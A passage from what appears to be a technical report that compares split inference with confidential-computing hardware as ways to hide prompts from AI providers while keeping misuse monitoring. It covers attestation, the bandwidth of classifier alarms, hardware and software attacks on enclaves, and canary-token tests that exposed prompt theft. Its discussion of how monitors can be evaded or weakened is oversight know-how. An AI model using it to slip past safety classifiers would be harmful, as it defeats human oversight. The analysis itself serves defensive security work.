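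The duty can fall on a model's host as well as its developer. Amazon runs automated detection on images that customers send to Bedrock or generate with it. It may block a request, store and review the image, and file a report. It also warns customers that they may have legal duties of their own. If an image model were split between device and cloud, Amazon would have no uploaded file to check, but it could still check generated images if the last layers ran on its servers.

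The EU AI Act's record-keeping rules apply mainly to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first. The maker must design the system to record events automatically, and both the maker and the organisation using it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't generally require those logs to contain prompt text, so a split system could comply by recording times, software versions and errors.

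If a hospital ran the first and last layers of a triage system on its own computers, it would control the records of what staff entered and what the system recommended. The hospital would have to keep those records, and the provider would have to keep records of what the layers on its servers computed. Someone investigating a wrong recommendation would need both.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under the Act to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. That duty stays with the provider even if the only readable record of an incident is on a customer's device, so a provider that splits such a model would need a contract requiring customers to report incidents to it.

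## Sealed hardware that reads the prompt on the provider's behalf

Instead of splitting the model, a bank that wants to hide its prompts from an AI provider can encrypt the complete prompt and send it to a cloud machine whose memory the provider's staff can't read. The machine decrypts the prompt, runs the whole model and encrypts the answer. A safety classifier on the same machine can read both the prompt and the answer as ordinary text, and the provider can write the software so that it receives only a short alarm. This technique, called confidential computing, is the main rival to split inference. Cohere began selling it to business customers in September 2026, and OpenAI began testing it with a few of its own in November.

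### How the hardware keeps the operator out

A model needs full access to the prompt and its own weights to compute an answer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to give the model that access without also giving it to the people involved. The data owner, the model owner and the company running the hardware should each be protected from the other two.

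The processor sets aside a protected area, usually called a trusted execution environment or enclave. It encrypts that area's memory so the machine's operating system can't read it, and disables the debugging tools an administrator would use to look inside. It also signs an attestation of the software it has loaded, as a phone can for an app.

Language models run mostly on graphics processors, which are separate from the main processor, so the protection has to cover both. Some graphics processors, such as Nvidia's H100, can form their own protected area. The prompt can then stay encrypted until it arrives there, or a protected area on the main processor can decrypt it and encrypt it again for the graphics processor. With the second method, a text classifier on the main processor could scan the prompt before it reaches the model.

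Early protected areas had little memory and needed specially written programs. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, explains that the newer confidential virtual machines run ordinary software. A provider could therefore move its existing guard model into one without rebuilding it to read activations.

### One request, step by step

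Suppose the hospital attacker sends the request for ransomware to a service of this kind.

1. The device sends the machine a random number and asks for an attestation.
2. The hardware signs a statement containing the random number, a fingerprint of the loaded software and a public encryption key. The matching secret key never leaves the protected area.
3. The device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of versions it accepts. It can do this itself, as in Phala's *Private Inference*, or use a separate attestation service, as Cohere's customers do with one run by Intel.
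4. The device encrypts the request to the machine's key and sends it. The provider's other servers pass it on without being able to read it.
5. Inside the protected area, the software decrypts the request. A probe or guard model checks it, the model writes an answer, and the classifier checks the answer too.
6. If the classifier finds misuse, the software stops the answer, sends out an alarm, or does both. Otherwise, it encrypts the answer to the device's key and returns it.

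The hardware has to sign the encryption key together with the fingerprint. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, a customer can check this binding before sending any data. Without the binding, someone between the device and the machine could substitute their own key, read the prompt and pass it on.

The key that encrypts the answer needs the same care. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a flaw in Venice, which resells private inference from other companies. This key travelled in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrote every time. An insider could have swapped in another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed the flaw since March.

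### What the provider's staff can see

The provider's staff still have the customer's account and payment details, and normally the network address, time and approximate size of each request. They don't have the prompt, the answer or the activations, and they get a classifier's verdict only if the software sends it out.

That verdict can be very short. OpenAI's *our commitment to zero data retention* describes a system in which it is only a category and a severity. With a hypothetical eight categories and four severity levels, the system could send 32 different alarms or "no alarm", making 33 possible messages. Each message could carry at most log₂ 33, or about 5 bits, which is less than two letters of text.

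The alarms would leak very little unless the software were designed to encode information in them. In that case, a thousand requests could carry about 630 bytes, enough for several passwords. Customers therefore need to know how the software selects its alarms as well as how short they are.

The hardware would enforce a less private rule just as reliably. For example, a provider could write the software to release the full text of any request that scored above a threshold to a human reviewer. Customers could find that rule and decide whether to accept it if the code were public. Otherwise, they could use the fingerprint only to confirm that the machine was running a particular program, without knowing what the program did.

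The hardware also does not require any monitoring. NEAR AI, which runs open-weight models in protected hardware, offers every account what it calls private, uncensored models for cybersecurity work. The company says it enforces limits in other ways.

### Five companies' systems

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles cloud requests for Apple Intelligence. *OpenPcc* (2026), a research paper on building a similar service from ordinary server hardware, calls it the state of the art. Apple's servers follow a security model like the iPhone's and run the AI model in an environment that outsiders can verify through attestation. *OpenPcc* considers Google's Private AI Compute much harder to verify, because Google hasn't released the source code or even a compiled copy for researchers to inspect.

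Both systems are already in use, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post warns that users still have to trust the hardware maker, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse. Trusting the monitoring systems is a bigger problem when the software is closed, since users can't find out what a monitor looks for or sends out.

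Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs sets out design principles, and *OpenPcc* describes it as a high-level overview without deployable software. One optional principle is that customers should be able to check that the system uses their data only for what is essential to inference and doesn't log it in a way that allows later access. A classifier that stops a harmful answer might satisfy that principle, but Anthropic's 30-day storage rule clearly wouldn't. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards comes closer because the customer keeps the stored text.

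According to Faisal, OpenAI's Private Inference keeps prompts and answers encrypted while attested hardware processes them. OpenAI announced the customer tests on 25 November 2026 but hasn't set a date for general release. Of the five companies, OpenAI makes the clearest connection to misuse monitoring, because it offers Private Inference together with Private Safety Processing. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team building this kind of infrastructure, argues that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Miller links to an OpenAI white paper on Private Safety Processing, so the paper planned for September seems to be public.

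Cohere, a Canadian AI company, makes the strongest promise of secrecy. Its Model Vault service gives each customer a dedicated copy of a model, and since 16 September 2026 it has offered protected hardware at no extra charge. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) quotes a Cohere director as saying that no one, including Cohere, can see customer data. Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere among the parties that customers don't have to trust, but notes that some of the hardware makers' low-level software is closed source.

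Cohere presents the service as a way to keep data from its own staff, with no equivalent of OpenAI's alarm. It plans to publish the full serving software so auditors can confirm that the software doesn't log, export or leak data. If Cohere added a safety classifier that reported to its staff, auditors could find it in that code.

### Where the protection can fail

Hardware is one weak point. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack on the Intel and AMD technologies that Cohere and many others use. Both technologies encrypt a server's memory but don't check that the processor is reading the latest data, so someone who controls the server's software and can briefly open the machine can make the processor read old data with a circuit board that costs under $200.

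On Intel's hardware, the researchers used this to read protected memory in its default mode. They also changed the fingerprint behind the attestation, so that a machine under the attacker's control could pass as a trusted one. Even a device that did everything correctly would then encrypt its prompt to the attacker. A remote hacker couldn't do this without help, but a data centre's own staff might, and confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from them.

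Ordinary software flaws are easier to exploit from a distance. In November 2026, an intruder used one to run code on a NEAR AI inference server. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the intruder could have observed requests in progress on that server, including confidential ones. The company says confidential computing doesn't protect against a flaw in the software inside the protected area. An attestation identifies that software but doesn't show that it is safe.

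Miller reports that teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every version of the software since July. In August it noted that certain control functions didn't require a password, but it missed the two other weaknesses that the intruder used along with that one. Apart from a 2025 review of one shared component, Miller knows of no professional audit of the software that NEAR AI, Phala and Venice depend on.

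Updates make such reviews harder because every new version has a new fingerprint. Safety classifiers need frequent updates to recognise new jailbreaks, and each update could change what the classifier reports. If devices accept updates automatically, the provider could introduce a harmful change before anyone has examined it. If they wait for an audit, the service has to run an outdated classifier or refuse to serve those devices.

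How often the device checks also matters. Cohere's director told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether full verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts. A report that arrives with the answer could reveal a problem, but only after the customer has sent the prompt.

Appeals depend on the customer sharing the flagged text, and a dishonest customer could send an invented, harmless conversation instead. Protected hardware could help by signing a hash of the flagged text along with the alarm. The hash would include a secret random number so that the provider couldn't use it to test guesses about the text. If the customer later disclosed the text and the number, the provider could confirm that it was the text the classifier had flagged.

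### What the canary tests found

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment that tested what happens to prompts after they leave the user. HD Moore of the security company Dragos planted bait, which security researchers call canary tokens, in about two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. Since each link and key appeared in only one prompt, anyone who used it must have obtained that prompt.

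The tests ran from July to November and revealed breaches at three companies that run AI models. None of the three knew until the researchers told them. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the largest breach exposed a couple of hundred of the fake keys. The thief took every request the researchers sent to that company during a few short periods in late October. These included requests the company had rejected before a model ran, which suggests the thief was copying traffic as it arrived. Some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention setting, which can't stop an intruder from copying a prompt while the company is processing it.

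OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many such companies, responded on 22 November. It calls these companies providers, but most are hosts as this report uses the term, because they run models that others made. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says it removed three of them and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 model services on its platform, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. It hadn't named the three companies by 1 December, and it doesn't say that they were the three that Dragos found breached.

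Miller says that one of them was apparently Phala, which runs models only in protected hardware. But the breached Phala server was in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the intruder came in through a monitoring dashboard outside that protection. Miller thinks the hardware would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. Others had already reported that Phala's production traffic passed through software left in the same kind of mode.

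The Phala case shows that a company can advertise protected hardware and still process prompts without it. A device that required a valid attestation should have refused to send anything to that server. But many people reach these companies through a service like OpenRouter, and according to Dragos, every company along that route can read the whole prompt.

The tests don't show that anyone broke properly configured confidential computing, but they can't rule it out, because a thief who copied prompts without trying a key or opening a link would have left no trace. One case is also weak evidence of how often protected services fail. Miller notes that these services carry at most 0.5 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic and so are overrepresented among the three removed, but three is too few to support a comparison.

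*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), by the privacy group anoni.net, reports that security monitoring software at MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, extracted links from prompts, stored them in logs and automatically opened some of them. Some of the prompts were marked for zero retention. MiniMax has disabled the mechanism on the routes where it confirmed the problem, and says it found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached outsiders. If MiniMax had run the software in attested hardware with public code, customers could have learned about the practice without planting bait links in prompts.

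### Compared with splitting the model

The table assumes that the provider has all the model's weights, that its protected hardware works as intended, and that users of the split versions have no private layers.

| | Protected hardware | Two-part split | Three-part split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Provider can't read it | Provider can reconstruct it | Provider can reconstruct it |
| Answer | Provider can't read it | Provider has the text | Provider can probably reconstruct it |
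| Network delay | About one round trip per answer, plus the attestation check | One round trip per token | One round trip per token |
| The device's job | Check the attestation and encrypt the prompt | Run the first layers correctly | Run the first and last layers correctly |
| Real-time monitoring | Any classifier, reading prompt and answer | Probe and output classifier | Probe |
| Text for an investigator | Only if the customer or the software releases it | Answers at once, prompts after inversion | Both after reconstruction |

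Protected hardware keeps prompts secret from the provider more effectively than a split does. A provider can recover text by inverting a split model's activations, but it can't get the text inside a properly protected machine, however much computing time it uses. If the protection fails, though, an intruder gets the text immediately, without inverting anything. A split may also suit someone who rents hardware for an open-weight model and has fine-tuned the first layers, since the split then gives some protection even if the host breaks its promises.

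Protected hardware is probably also much faster than split inference, although there is little direct evidence for language models on graphics processors. Google Cloud timed the training of a model on ordinary processors with and without Intel's protection. Training took about 10 per cent longer with protection, as the protected machine was 4.14 times as fast as an older server and the unprotected one 4.54 times as fast. If the same slowdown applied to Mistral 7B on Cunningham's graphics card, a 300-token answer would take about 8.5 seconds, compared with 36 in his split system.

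The two approaches also differ in who has to trust whose machine. With a guard model on the phone, the provider has to trust that the user hasn't altered the app. With protected hardware, the classifier reads exactly the text that the model reads, so altering the app doesn't help an attacker get past it. But the user has to trust the provider's machine and rely on the app to check the attestation properly. If the provider also wrote the app, a cautious user would want someone else to examine it.

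Real-time monitoring should work about as well in protected hardware as on an ordinary cloud service. A guard model could read the ransomware request before the main model began to answer, then assess the answer alongside the request. This would catch disguises, such as chemicals renamed as food flavourings, that an output classifier in a two-part split might miss. The software could also compare an uploaded image with a database of known abuse material, which is impossible with activations alone.

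Investigators are worse off with sealed hardware, because they might receive only a label such as "malware, high severity". A provider running a two-part split would have the program itself in its records and could reconstruct the request the next day. Finding patterns across sessions would also take more work in sealed hardware, because the software would need encrypted storage that only it could read, or logs that the customer keeps.

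A provider could combine the two approaches by running the cloud's share of a split model in protected hardware. An intruder who broke into that hardware would then find activations instead of prompts, and would still have to invert them to recover the prompts. But the split would delay each token for every user.
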